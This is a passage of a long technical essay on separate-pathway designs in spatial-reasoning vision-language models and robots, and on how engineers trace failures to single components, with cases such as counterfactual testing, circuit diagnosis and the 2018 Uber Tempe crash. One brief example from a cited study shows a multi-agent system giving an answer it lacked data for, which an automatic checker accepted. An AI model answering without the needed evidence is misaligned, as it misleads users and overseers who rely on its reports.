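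The second stage used spatial questions and their answers. The semantic expert always learned from these, but Hu and colleagues compared three ways of treating the geometric expert: freezing it, training it on the answers alone, and training it on the answers while still correcting its geometry. In a trial on indoor scenes, the third option improved both the answers and the geometry. Strong interference between the two tasks should have made at least one worse, although having separate experts may already have limited the interference.

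The third option needs scenes with known geometry throughout, which are scarce. The main version of G²VLM therefore freezes the geometric expert, while G²VLM-SR, a version specialised in spatial questions, trains that expert on the answers alone.

This choice affects what a person can check. In the frozen version, the three-dimensional reconstruction stays as accurate as it was after the first stage. In G²VLM-SR, the second stage doesn't reward accurate reconstruction, so the expert might produce a poor reconstruction and still contribute good information to the answer. In both versions, the experts exchange vectors in all 28 layers, and people can't read these vectors directly.

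### What the geometric expert adds

SPAR-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, has 20 kinds of question at three levels. Low-level questions cover depths and distances, medium-level questions cover differences between views of a scene, and high-level questions cover relations between objects or how a scene would look from another viewpoint. The average score weights all 20 kinds equally.

| Version | Average | Low | Medium | High |
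|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (Qwen2-VL-2B) | 24.60 | 19.43 | 27.55 | 28.22 |
| Base model tuned on spatial data | 48.93 | 56.31 | 24.82 | 50.42 |
| G²VLM, geometric expert frozen | 41.66 | 56.49 | 32.60 | 31.49 |
| G²VLM-SR, geometric expert tuned | 54.87 | 59.99 | 36.27 | 56.51 |

G²VLM-SR scores 30.27 points more than the base model. Tuning the base model on spatial data, without the geometric expert, gains 24.33 of those points. The geometric expert adds the other 5.94, about a fifth.

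That fraction depends on a very low starting point. Guessing according to how often each answer occurs would score 32.74, well above the base model's score. Some of the gain from tuning may therefore come from learning how to answer such questions at all, especially since the tuning data included a large training set from the makers of SPAR-Bench.

The 5.94-point gain doesn't isolate the effect of separation either, because the geometric expert also adds a second encoder, another 28 layers of weights and training on many three-dimensional scenes. A single larger expert with the same training might improve as much. Hu and colleagues found that two encoders worked better than one, but the second was trained differently from the first, so its features may matter more than its being separate.

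A comparison of three versions of the geometric expert gives better evidence that the geometric training itself helps. The versions had the same number of weights but used attention differently, for example by restricting it to one frame at a time. The version that learned geometry best also scored highest on SPAR-Bench, with 54.87 against 53.64 and 52.34 for the other two.

The geometric expert helped most at the medium level, where it added 11.45 points to the tuned base model's score. This makes sense, because comparing views depends on working out how the camera has moved. The resulting score of 36.27 is still below the 38.25 expected from guessing by frequency at that level.

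The frozen version scores 7.27 points less than the tuned base model, even though it has a geometric expert and the base model has none. This gap would show that separation reduces accuracy only if both had trained on the same questions for the same length of time, which the paper doesn't establish. It lists the training data once for all versions, and it describes the frozen version as depending on "abundant video data" for its spatial reasoning.

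The scores at each level make it plausible that the two models were trained differently. The frozen version matches the tuned base model at the low level, beats it at the medium level, and falls behind only at the high level, where its score of 31.49 is about what guessing by frequency would give. The tuned base model learned to answer the high-level questions without any geometry, and the frozen version's semantic expert could have learned to do the same. The fixed geometric features may have interfered, but training on too few high-level questions would produce the same pattern.

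Freezing an expert is also different from keeping its weights separate. G²VLM-SR keeps its experts' weights as separate as the frozen version does, but scores 13.21 points higher. If the two versions were otherwise trained the same way, the gap would show the value of letting the geometric expert adapt to the questions. That adaptation also makes the expert's reconstruction less reliable for diagnosing errors.

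### Adding a geometry encoder

A simpler design keeps one language model and gives it a second vision encoder. The survey *How Far are VLMs from Visual Spatial Intelligence?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that standard encoders learn to match whole images with captions, which favours the gist of a scene over exact positions. VLM-3R therefore adds features from CUT3R, a network that reconstructs scenes from several views, and Spatial-MLLM adds features from a similar network, VGGT. Both freeze the geometry encoder and train the rest of the model to use its features.

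*SpatialGeo* (Guo, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the weakness of the standard encoder with two photographs of the same scene at different focal lengths. CLIP's features for the two were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The features from MoGe, a network that recovers three-dimensional shape from one image, had a similarity of 0.69. This is only one pair, but the result fits the conflict between recognition, which benefits from ignoring size, and measurement, which depends on it.

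SpatialGeo alternates CLIP tokens and MoGe tokens in the sequence that the language model receives. On questions about sizes and distances, its average accuracy was at least 8 per cent above that of the next best model. It also beat LLaVA-1.5, the model it builds on, after Guo and colleagues tuned that model on the same data, so the extra training questions alone can't explain the gain. But SpatialGeo also benefits from MoGe's earlier training on geometry.

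A model may also fail to use its second encoder. Guo and colleagues hid the CLIP features 30 per cent of the time during the second stage of training to stop the language model from relying on CLIP alone, and this improved the results. So even if an engineer finds that the geometry encoder works well, they can't assume that a given answer drew on it.

The survey describes one case in which separation itself seems to matter. SpatialRGPT and RoboRefer both receive a depth map along with the image, but SpatialRGPT uses the same encoder for both inputs, while RoboRefer has a separate encoder for depth. According to Yu and colleagues, the separate encoder avoids interference and helps RoboRefer keep its general ability to answer questions about images.

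### Writing the geometry out as text

Jun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Encoding for Spatial Reasoning in Vision-Language Models*, give the language model its geometry in a form that people can read too. One existing network, SAM-3, outlines the objects in each video frame. Another, DA-3, estimates depth and the position of the camera. An ordinary program then converts each pixel of an object into a point in space. If a pixel is *a* columns to the right of the image's centre and *b* rows below it, at depth *z*, the point lies

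*x* = *az* / *f* to the right and *y* = *bz* / *f* down,

where *f* is the camera's focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 1,000, a pixel 200 columns to the right at a depth of 2 metres is 0.4 metres to the right of the camera's line of sight.

The program puts the points from all frames into one coordinate system and merges repeated sightings of the same object. Two sightings can count as one object only if they belong to the same class, overlap in space and never appear in the same frame. The program then writes the objects' positions, sizes, counts and distances into the prompt, for example "1.18 meters", and none of these steps requires training.

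Jun and colleagues tested four small open models on VSI-Bench, a set of spatial questions about videos. The models averaged 53.1 with video frames alone, 53.3 with the code alone and 57.1 with both. The code helped most on questions about distances in metres. Scores on those questions ranged from 34.2 to 43.2 with frames alone and from 65.4 to 67.3 with the code alone. People score 47.0 on them.

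The code suits this test unusually well because Jun and colleagues designed its entries around the benchmark's question types. For example, it gives only the length of an object's longest side, which is the measurement the benchmark tests. It would have no entry for the direction a cup's handle points.

Because the code is readable, some failures are easy to locate. All four models scored 41.4 on counting objects with the code alone, compared with 58.1 to 70.3 with frames alone. Four different language models are unlikely to make the same number of mistakes independently, so the fault must lie in the code. Jun and colleagues point out that the program can't count an object that SAM-3 never outlines.

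One of the models, InternVL3.5-2B, failed in the opposite way. When judging which objects were closer, it scored 54.9 with the frames alone, 61.0 with the code alone and only 43.8 with both. The code was the same each time, so the loss must have come from how the language model combined it with the frames.

A model can also request a measurement only when a question calls for one. SpatialBot, as described in the survey by Yu and colleagues, chooses a point in the image, requests the depth there and receives the number as text. An engineer could check both the choice of point and the number.

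### Separate control of arm and gripper

*DAM-VLA* (Peng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's control at a different point, after a single vision-language model has processed the camera image and the instruction. A router then produces a weight between 0 and 1. If the weight is below 0.5, an arm model controls the next few movements, and otherwise a gripper model does. The arm model also receives a token that summarises the whole image, while the gripper model receives one meant to carry local detail.

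During training, errors near the moments when the gripper opened or closed counted more for the gripper model, and errors at other times counted more for the arm model. The two models differ in their weights, part of their input, and the movements emphasized in their training.

In simulation, the full system succeeded in 78 per cent of attempts on average, compared with 58 per cent for a basic version with one action model. The split into two action models seems to help only in combination with the other changes. With extra image tokens and a better weighting of errors, one action model and two action models both reached 66 per cent. The rate rose to 78 per cent when the router and the two action models also took their features from different layers of the language model. With this change but without the extra tokens and weighting, two action models reached only 60 per cent.

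In Goodale and Milner's account, the dorsal stream controls both reaching and gripping, so DAM-VLA splits one stream's job between two action models. An engineer can record the router's weight to see which action model was in control. But both action models depend on vectors from the same vision-language model, so the error behind a bad movement may have started there.

*Human-to-Robot Interaction* (Canh, Tran and colleagues, 2026) more clearly separates deciding what to do from doing it. One stage processes a video of a person and writes a short command, such as "Picking the blue block up". A separate stage, which learned by trial and error, carries it out. If the command names the wrong block, anyone can notice the mistake by reading it. But the command leaves out everything else in the video, including how the person held the block.

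### What each design separates

The designs differ most in where their parts meet.

| Design | What is separate | Where the parts meet | Can a person read what passes between them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stream video network | Input, weights and output | After both have scored every action | Yes, two lists of scores |
| SlowFast | Frame rate and weights | At four points and in the final classifier | No |
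| Semantic grasping | Objective and output; also weights in the best version | In a final multiplication | Yes, two probabilities |
| CLIPort | Part of the input and the weights | At several layers and in the final map | No |
| G²VLM | Encoders, weights, first-stage objective and output | In all 28 layers | No, though one expert also outputs a reconstruction |
| Added geometry encoder | Encoder weights and earlier training | At or before the language model's input | No |
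| Geometric code | Weights, earlier training and output | In the prompt | Yes, text and measurements |
| DAM-VLA | Part of the input, action-model weights and objective | In the shared model that feeds both | Only the router's weight |
| Human-to-robot pipeline | Input, weights, objective and output | In a short command | Yes, an action and an object |

Separate weights evidently don't make an interface readable. G²VLM has two complete sets of layers, yet its experts exchange vectors throughout. In the geometric code, by contrast, the parts exchange only text. The readable designs are also limited because their designers had to decide in advance which facts would pass through the interface.

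### Did the brain guide these designs?

Several of the papers mention the brain, but it seems to have influenced few details of their designs. Simonyan and Zisserman say their network is related to the two-stream hypothesis but "do not investigate this connection any further". Feichtenhofer and colleagues were partly inspired by two classes of cell in the retina, the same classes that *ReGraph* imitates, and call their own analogy "rough and premature". They argue mainly from how things behave in videos, where a waving hand, for example, remains a hand, so a system can check what it is less often than how it is moving.

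*CLIPort* describes its streams as "broadly inspired by (or vaguely analogous to)" the two-stream hypothesis. It cites three papers for this, which cover cells in the visual systems of cats and macaques and the separation of form, colour, movement and depth, but none is by Ungerleider and Mishkin or by Goodale and Milner. The design combines two existing systems, one good at matching images with words and the other at precise placement.

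Jang and colleagues' grasping robot is the strongest case of the two-stream hypothesis actually guiding a design. One stream identifies objects and the other predicts whether an action will work, which is close to the distinction between perception and action. G²VLM also uses the hypothesis to assign jobs to its experts. But its layout resembles that of Bagel, an earlier model with one expert for understanding images and another for generating them, and much of its geometric side follows existing reconstruction networks. Peng and colleagues and Jun and colleagues chose separate parts based on what their tasks required, without drawing on the brain.

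Papers don't always record where an idea came from, so the brain may have influenced these designs more than the citations show. Even so, it offered little guidance on where to join the pathways, the decision that matters most for tracing faults. The 2014 video network joins its streams at the end and G²VLM joins its experts in every layer, yet both papers cite the same hypothesis as a basis for their designs.

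### General models without a split

Newer general models have closed much of the spatial gap without a separate geometry component. In the VSI-Bench scores that Jun and colleagues collected, Qwen2.5-VL scores 32.3 with 7 billion parameters. Qwen3-VL scores 52.8 with only 4 billion, and the 4-billion version of Qwen3.5 scores 57.4. Spatial-MLLM, which is about the same size and has an added geometry encoder, scores 46.3.

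Jun and colleagues took the older scores from another paper and call the comparison approximate. The gap suggests that better general training can help more than a specialised part, but it doesn't show that Spatial-MLLM's geometry encoder was useless, because Spatial-MLLM also builds on an older model. Larger models also did well in some of the tests of G²VLM. On OST-Bench, which tests understanding of a scene as it unfolds over time, G²VLM-SR scored 37.02, while Qwen2.5-VL with 72 billion parameters scored 50.54 and GPT-4o scored 53.05.

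Explicit geometry still helps when a question requires measurement. On questions about distances in metres, Qwen3.5-4B scores 37.6 from frames alone and 67.1 when it also gets the code. Its average over all questions rises much less, from 57.4 to 59.5. These are small models, so the results don't show how far the largest current models have closed the remaining gap.

The first half of premise 3 has some support, because an encoder trained for recognition can discard spatial information that a system needs. The second half has much less support, because although systems often improve when engineers add geometric information or training, few comparisons isolate the benefit of a separate pathway.

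## What it takes to trace a failure to one part

Separate pathways might be worth having even if they didn't improve accuracy, if their errors were independent enough for most failures to have one source (premise 4) and an observer could find that source (premise 5).

### Detection, location, explanation and repair

Suppose the table-clearing robot closes its gripper on empty air beside a glass. Detecting the failure means noticing that the gripper is empty. Locating it means finding the part whose error caused it, here the where part, which estimated the glass's position 5 centimetres too far to the left. Explaining it means giving the reason for that error, perhaps that the part estimates depth badly for transparent objects. Repairing it means making the robot succeed, which may not require changing the where part, since the engineer could add a touch sensor to the gripper instead.

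People can do one of these jobs without the others. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied 536 failed runs of systems in which several language models work together on web tasks. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023, and the system failed because it never obtained the weather records. On a complete rerun, it answered 30 per cent, noting that it had relied on general historical patterns. The automatic checker accepted this answer, although the system still didn't have the records.

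A repair can also work when it is made somewhere other than the original error. *ReplayRCA* (2026), a test of how well people or programs diagnose failures in AI agents, gives credit for a diagnosis if acting on it makes the run succeed, even if it misses the earliest cause. That score is sensible for someone who only wants a working system, but it doesn't test premise 5, which is about where the error occurred.

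### The counterfactual test

The most direct way to locate a failure is to correct one part's output, rerun everything that depends on it, and see whether the failure disappears. Let *F*(*S*) be 1 if the system fails after an engineer corrects the parts in the set *S*, and 0 if it succeeds. The test blames part *i* when

*F*(∅) = 1 and *F*({*i*}) = 0,

which means that the system fails with no correction and succeeds with that one. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a "decisive error" in much this way for Who&When, a collection of failure logs from systems of several language models. If several errors qualify, they choose the earliest.

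The condition *F*(∅) = 1 is easy to overlook. When Luan and colleagues simply reran their failed tasks, the same failure recurred only 68 per cent of the time. They also repeated 54 successful runs three times each, and 39 of the 54 failed at least once, so a success after a correction may be luck. They therefore replayed the recorded steps up to a chosen point and let only the later steps vary, which raised the recurrence rate to 81 per cent.

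Restoring the earlier state exactly is difficult. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) restarted a simulated task from saved states that matched byte for byte. The restarted runs differed from the original in 9 of 24 cases when simulated tools failed 5 per cent of the time, and in 20 of 24 when they failed 20 per cent of the time. The runs differed because the saved states left out the current position in the program's stream of random numbers. Restarted copies all agreed with each other, so comparing them would not have revealed the problem. Restoring the position made all 24 match the original. The final grades were the same throughout, so it's unclear how much such differences matter in practice.

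If some randomness remains, an engineer can rerun the system many times with and without the correction and compare the failure rates. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a similar comparison, but it has the model redo a step instead of supplying the right answer.

### A captioning system with three suspects

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) applied the test to a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the picture. A language model, which doesn't receive the picture, turns these words into up to 500 candidate captions. A reranker then chooses the caption that best fits the picture. Paid online workers corrected each part's output, the researchers reran the rest of the system, and workers judged the new captions for 1,000 photographs.

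| Part corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Visual detector | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

Correcting the reranker helped more than improving the detector, which the system's designers had expected to help most. The full set of corrections and judgements cost $1,850, so the test was affordable for a system of this size.

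Errors in individual captions were sometimes harder to trace to one component. One caption read "A blender sitting on top of a cake", though the photograph contained no blender. The detector had listed a blender with a fairly low score, the language model had built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker had chosen that sentence despite the low score. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses the same caption and argues that it is hard to blame a single component because the components' responsibilities have no clear boundaries. The counterfactual test can show which corrections would remove the blender, but if more than one would, someone still has to decide which component was responsible.

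Some corrections made captions worse. For a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector had wrongly listed a computer. With the corrected list, the language model gave a low probability to a teddy bear in glasses, and the new caption mentioned a person instead.

About 13 per cent of captions remained unsatisfactory after workers had corrected all three parts. Perfect parts might fail less often, because workers could only remove or reorder the language model's captions, not write new ones. But in one case the design itself was the limit, because the picture showed a guitar and "guitar" was not among the 1,000 words the detector could use.

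### Four conditions for the test

Nushi and colleagues could correct the detector's output because it was a list of words that people could read. In G²VLM, two experts exchange vectors in every layer, and nobody could write out the right vector by hand. Activation patching partly gets around this by copying in internal values from a run on another input.

Tracing a failure to one part requires an oracle for each part, which is a reference for what that part's output should have been. For the robot's where part, the oracle could be a tape measure, and for the what part, a person looking at the table. The oracle has to judge a part by the input that part received. Otherwise, the last part in a chain would always seem to be at fault, because correcting the robot's final command removes the failure whatever caused it. Nushi and colleagues followed this rule by hiding the photograph from workers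 who corrected the language model's captions.

Engineers without an oracle can sometimes swap parts instead. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a check that changes only the agent, the software around it or the environment, to see whether the failure follows the one being tested. An engineer could likewise move the where part to a second robot and see whether that robot then misplaces glasses.

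Tracing a failure to one part requires that the parts' errors not be strongly linked. If two parts tend to err in the same runs, correcting one will often leave the other's error in place.

**A stable interface.** When an engineer corrects what one part passes to the next, the corrected value has to keep the same form and meaning, and the next part has to work properly with it. Joint training can break this condition. Suppose the where part usually reports positions 2 centimetres too far to the left, and the gripper's controller has learned to reach 2 centimetres to the right of them. One day the where part is off by 5 centimetres and the robot misses a cup. The engineer enters the true position, but the gripper reaches 2 centimetres to the right of the cup and misses again, so the test wrongly rules out the where part as the cause of the failure. The teddy bear caption shows that a correct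 input can cause trouble even in a system whose parts were trained separately.

### Why linked errors are harder to diagnose

A calculation shows how much premise 4 depends on the parts' errors being independent. Suppose the robot's what part and where part each err in 10 per cent of runs, a part that combines their outputs errs in 5 per cent, and any error makes the robot fail. If the errors are independent, the robot succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.77, so it fails in 23 per cent of runs. The probability that only the what part errs is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.0855. Adding the corresponding figures for the other two parts gives a probability of 0.2115 that exactly one part errs, which accounts for 92 per cent of all failures.

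If the "where" part errs in 60 per cent of the runs in which the "what" part errs, and each part's overall error rate stays the same, both parts err in 6 per cent of runs instead of 1 per cent.

| Which parts err | Independent errors | Linked errors |
|---|---|---|
| What part alone | 8.55% of runs | 3.8% of runs |
| Where part alone | 8.55% | 3.8% |
| Combining part alone | 4.05% | 4.3% |
| More than one part | 1.9% | 6.4% |
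| All failures | 23.05% | 18.3% |
| Failures with a single culprit | 92% | 65% |

The linked system is more reliable because the same number of errors is concentrated in fewer runs. It's also harder to diagnose, because in 35 per cent of its failures the robot still fails whichever single part is corrected, so correcting one part at a time doesn't identify the cause. An engineer who compared the two designs only by success rate would choose the linked one.

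Parts with separate weights can still make correlated errors. Both may receive the same dark image or depend on the same vision encoder, and similar training data may cause them to fail on the same kinds of input. To measure the correlation, engineers would have to compare the rate at which both parts err on the same input with the product of their separate error rates.

### When the checks make mistakes

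These figures apply only if the engineer knows which outputs are wrong. Suppose instead that an automatic check on each part flags 90 per cent of wrong outputs (its sensitivity) and passes 95 per cent of right ones (its specificity). If one part's output is wrong, the checks flag only that part with probability 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.81. They flag nothing in about 9 per cent of cases, the faulty part along with at least one working part in another 9 per cent, and only working parts in the remaining 1 per cent.

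The checks therefore trace about 75 per cent of all failures to a single part in the independent system (0.92 × 0.81), compared with 53 per cent in the linked system. They also raise at least one false alarm in 14 per cent of runs without any error, so an engineer can't treat a flag as proof of an error.

The calculation assumes that the three checks make their mistakes independently, which may not hold if one language model does all the checking. A check's measured accuracy may also be misleading. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) examined models trained to find the faulty step in runs of an agent that plays text games. The models scored at least 99.7 per cent, but mainly by finding where the agent's reasoning stopped. Adding more task-related reasoning after that point lowered the scores by 31 to 99 points.

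Those runs came from *Who&When Pro*, a set of 12,326 failures with known causes. *ReCast* (2026) explains that each failure was made by inserting one error into a successful run, and the result was kept only if the run then failed. This makes the labels trustworthy, but because every failure has one planted cause, the set can't be used to estimate how often ordinary failures have a single source.

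### Root errors and their consequences

One error can make two outputs wrong. Suppose the "where" part uses the "what" part's label to estimate distance, treating a cup that looks small as far away. If the "what" part labels a bowl as a cup, the distance estimate will be wrong too. Checks on both parts would correctly flag both outputs, even though the error began in the "what" part.

The engineer can test whether the wrong label caused the wrong distance by correcting the label and rerunning both the where part and the combining part. If the distance is now right and the robot succeeds, the wrong label caused both the wrong distance and the failure. If the distance is still wrong, the where part had some other problem. Reusing the where part's recorded output would spoil the test, because the old distance would stay wrong whatever the label was.

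In the linked system, the where part errs in 60 per cent of runs when the what part errs, and in about 4 per cent otherwise. If wrong labels cause that whole difference, correcting one part and rerunning the rest would remove about 94 per cent of failures, rather than 65 per cent. If poor light causes it, correcting the label would not correct the distance, and the figure would stay at 65 per cent. The error rates are the same in both cases, so the engineer has to do the rerun to tell which cause is at work. A system whose where part depends on its what part, but not vice versa, can therefore be easier to diagnose than one with two unconnected parts that share a weakness.

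### When several sets of faults fit

Engineers met the same problem in electronic circuits. *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (Reiter, 1987) defines a diagnosis as a minimal set of components that, if they were faulty and all the others worked, would fit both the system's description and its observed behavior. The set is minimal if removing any component would make it stop fitting, and a failure can have several such sets.

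de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, use a circuit with three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, each of which should output 6. One adder, A1, sums the outputs of M1 and M2, and another, A2, sums those of M2 and M3, so both sums should be 12. A1's output is 10 and A2's is 12. Four diagnoses fit:

- A1 is faulty.
- M1 is faulty.
- M2 and A2 are both faulty.
- M2 and M3 are both faulty.

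M2 can't be the only faulty part, because an output of 4 from M2 would have made both sums 10, and the second sum was 12. If M2 did output 4, another fault must have added 2 to the second sum.

If each component fails 1 per cent of the time, A1 and M1 are the most likely to be faulty, at about 48 per cent each. The best next step is to measure M1's output, since that separates them. The output is 6, which is correct, so the probability that A1 alone is faulty rises to 94 per cent. But the faulty components are M2 and A2, whose errors cancel in the second sum, and it takes two more measurements to find this out. De Kleer and Williams suggest that diagnosis could stop at a probability of, for example, 90 per cent, or higher if a mistake would be serious, but stopping at 90 per cent here would have meant replacing A1, a working adder.

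The preference for a single fault depends on the assumption that components fail independently, which Reiter also makes. If each component fails 1 per cent of the time, adding one more to a diagnosis makes the diagnosis 99 times less likely. If each errs 10 per cent of the time, like the parts in the robot, the larger diagnosis is only 9 times less likely, and links between the errors can reduce that factor further. De Kleer and Williams note that their method could allow for such links, but only with a lot of data.

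Learned parts also lack much of what makes faults in a circuit traceable. A multiplier has an exact specification and, in this theory, behaves the same way every time. In *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, Hamscher and Davis (1987) thought that diagnosis was largely solved for simple, static devices. They thought the real difficulties were devices that are complicated or change over time, and components that fail in unanticipated ways. A trained vision network can present all of these difficulties.

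Reruns can still distinguish some of the possibilities. In *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) look for every minimal set of corrections that restores success. A result of {{what, where}} means that both parts need correcting, while {{what}, {where}} means that correcting either one is enough. They ran 24 trials with four language-model agents. Correcting one message at a time missed every case in which two needed correcting, but their method, which also tries pairs, found the right sets in all 24 trials.

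The method depends on an oracle to supply a correct version of each message. It also requires knowing which messages influence which. When Li and colleagues hid a tenth of those connections in simulated workflows, the share of cases with a completely correct result fell from 100 to 55 per cent. Undocumented links between parts would cause the same problem in a robot.

### Failures that lie in no part

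Sometimes every part meets its specification and the system still fails. Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup that sits to the right of a bowl. The what part lists items from most to least certain and outputs "cup, bowl". The where part lists positions from left to right. The combining part joins the first name to the first position and the second to the second, as its designers intended. The robot then reaches left for the cup and picks up the bowl.

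This is the binding problem that Han and Sereno's separate pathways raised. An oracle that corrects one part at a time can't find it, because both names and both positions are already right. In Reiter's theory, if the observations match what the system should do with every component working, the only diagnosis is the empty set. The fault here is in the system's description, but de Kleer and Williams assume that the device's design is correct. They count broken connections among the possible faults, but this connection works as designed. *Online Model-based Diagnosis for Multiple, Intermittent and Interaction Faults* (Kuhn, de Kleer and Liu) later extended the approach to machines such as printers, where components that handle the same object can interact in complex ways.

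The combining part is supposed to say what is where, but neither list contains the information it needs to match names to positions. Blaming it would therefore be a mistake, and retraining it on the same two lists wouldn't help. If the two lists give *k* items in unrelated orders, it would match every name to the right position with probability 1/*k*!, which is 1/2 for two items and 1/6 for three.

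An engineer can test for this failure by reversing the list from the "what" part and rerunning the combining part. If the robot's answer now swaps the positions of the cup and the bowl, it depends on the order of the list, which has nothing to do with where the items are. Tests on tables with a single item would never reveal this.

Binding failures can be removed by numbering the items, so that each name and each position carries the number of the item it describes. But both parts then have to use the same division of the scene into items, which creates a new shared source of error. If the software that makes this division treats a cup and its saucer as one item, the name and the position may both be wrong.

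## Tracing failures in systems with separate parts

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car, a modified Volvo running the company's experimental software, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software classified each object in one step and predicted its path in another, and the car recorded the results of both. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent agency that investigates transport accidents, used these records to reconstruct the last few seconds before the crash. The crash is therefore a useful test of whether separate parts make a failure easier to trace.

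### The Tempe crash

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains how the software predicted movement. The software classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other", then assigned it a goal based on that classification. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, usually got the goal of continuing along that lane. The software generated possible paths from the goal and the object's tracking history, which recorded where it had already been detected. An "other" object got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.

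Radar first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The later classifications came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and the left lane |
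| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The woman was crossing from the left, and a second or two of her positions would probably have been enough to tell that she was heading for the car's lane. But the system discarded those positions each time it relabeled her. When a label lasted long enough for a new history to begin, the system wrongly assumed that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. Although the sensors kept detecting her, uncertainty about what she was led to wrong predictions of where she would go.

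The software identified the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to do much. It was designed to hold back emergency braking for one second while it checked the hazard, because Uber worried about false alarms. It also could not brake harder than 7 m/s² or increase its braking faster than 5 m/s³. Going from no braking to the maximum would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left.

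In a counterfactual test, an engineer looks for a single correction that could have prevented the crash. Classifying the woman as a pedestrian from the start might have prevented it. The software gave no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could predict their path from their observed speed if the label stayed the same. Keeping the tracking history when the label changed might also have been enough. The classifier made errors, but the rule linking it to path prediction made them much more harmful. An engineer who tested path prediction by itself, with stable labels, would have missed this problem.

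Nobody seems to have tested these corrections one at a time. After the crash, Uber ran the recorded sensor data through a September 2018 version of the software, which kept an object's history when its label changed, no longer held back emergency braking, and included other changes. Uber told the NTSB that this version would have classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and begun braking more than 4 seconds before it. That suggests the new software would have avoided the crash, but it doesn't show which change mattered. Since the new version classified her correctly, the change to tracking history may not have affected the result.

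The NTSB gave a different explanation of the crash in its official report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It found that the probable cause was the failure of the operator in the driver's seat to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate safety culture, the pedestrian's decision to cross away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving.

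The board's finding is compatible with the faults in the software, because the software was experimental and Uber relied on the operator to step in when it failed. An engineer who looked only for the faulty software part would have found something worth fixing but missed the operator's failure to step in.

The separate outputs still made the investigation much easier, because investigators could compare each label and each predicted path with what the woman was doing. They also needed Uber to supply the data and a playback of the sensor information. The recorded outputs alone would have shown that the predicted path kept returning to "static", but not necessarily why.

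### Finding the faulty module in driving software

One crash isn't enough to tell how often this kind of tracing works. Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, reviews research on two ways to build self-driving cars. Modular systems have separate stages for tasks such as perception, planning and control, while end-to-end systems use one learned model to turn sensor readings into driving commands. Kapse says errors are easier to trace in modular systems, but bases this on earlier literature rather than an experiment on diagnosis. Kapse also points out that errors spread between modules, as when perception misclassifies a traffic light and planning then chooses a dangerous path.

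Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often a program could find the module responsible for a failure in Apollo, Baidu's modular driving system. In one example, the car stayed behind a nearly stationary vehicle that it should have overtaken. The planning module had responded sensibly to a wrong forecast. The prediction module had predicted that the other vehicle would move into the car's path, because a faulty filter had removed the correct forecast from its list of candidates.

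The HINT program uses language models to suggest which modules may have caused a failure and check them against the recording. It tests whether a module's output makes sense given its input, and whether an error there would explain what the later modules did. HINT identified the right module for eight of nine real bugs from Apollo's history. With so few cases, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 52 per cent to nearly 100 per cent.

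HINT also reconstructs the traffic scene on a map and describes it in words. Without this step, it identified the right module in only three of the nine cases, and half the attempts ran out of time. The modules' recorded outputs were evidently hard to judge without knowing what was happening on the road. A simpler method, which marked any module as faulty if its output broke a rule, also did worse than HINT. It could not distinguish a module that started an error from one that passed it on. When HINT was wrong, it usually picked a module next to the faulty one, for much the same reason.

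These results are encouraging for premise 5, but the faults were easier to define than many faults in a trained network. Each was in a piece of program code, and the researchers confirmed that the system passed the test without the fault and failed with it. The faults were in prediction, planning and control, so the experiment didn't cover perception, where a neural network may misrecognise something. Finding the faulty module is also only a first step, since Apollo's prediction module has more than 29,000 lines of code and HINT had to search further to find the faulty section.

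Neither Kapse nor Zheng, Li and colleagues compared diagnosis in modular and end-to-end systems. A fair comparison would give engineers failures from both in the same traffic scenes and measure how often they found a cause and confirmed it by fixing it. The claim that modular cars are easier to debug is plausible, and the Tempe records support it, but without such an experiment nobody can say how large the advantage is.

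### Navigation agents with an oracle for every part

Engineers can test individual parts more thoroughly in a simulator, where much of the correct information is available. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with agents that follow written instructions to find an object in a simulated building. Its method, CanTest, divides each agent's work into four capabilities and has an oracle for each: perception, memory, planning and decision.

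When an agent fails, CanTest looks for outputs that differ from the oracles' expected outputs and applies the counterfactual test to each. If several corrections would each make the run succeed, it attributes the failure to the earliest error.

Chen and colleagues then repaired the failures by correcting the capability that CanTest had flagged as the cause. The table shows the range of results for three agents.

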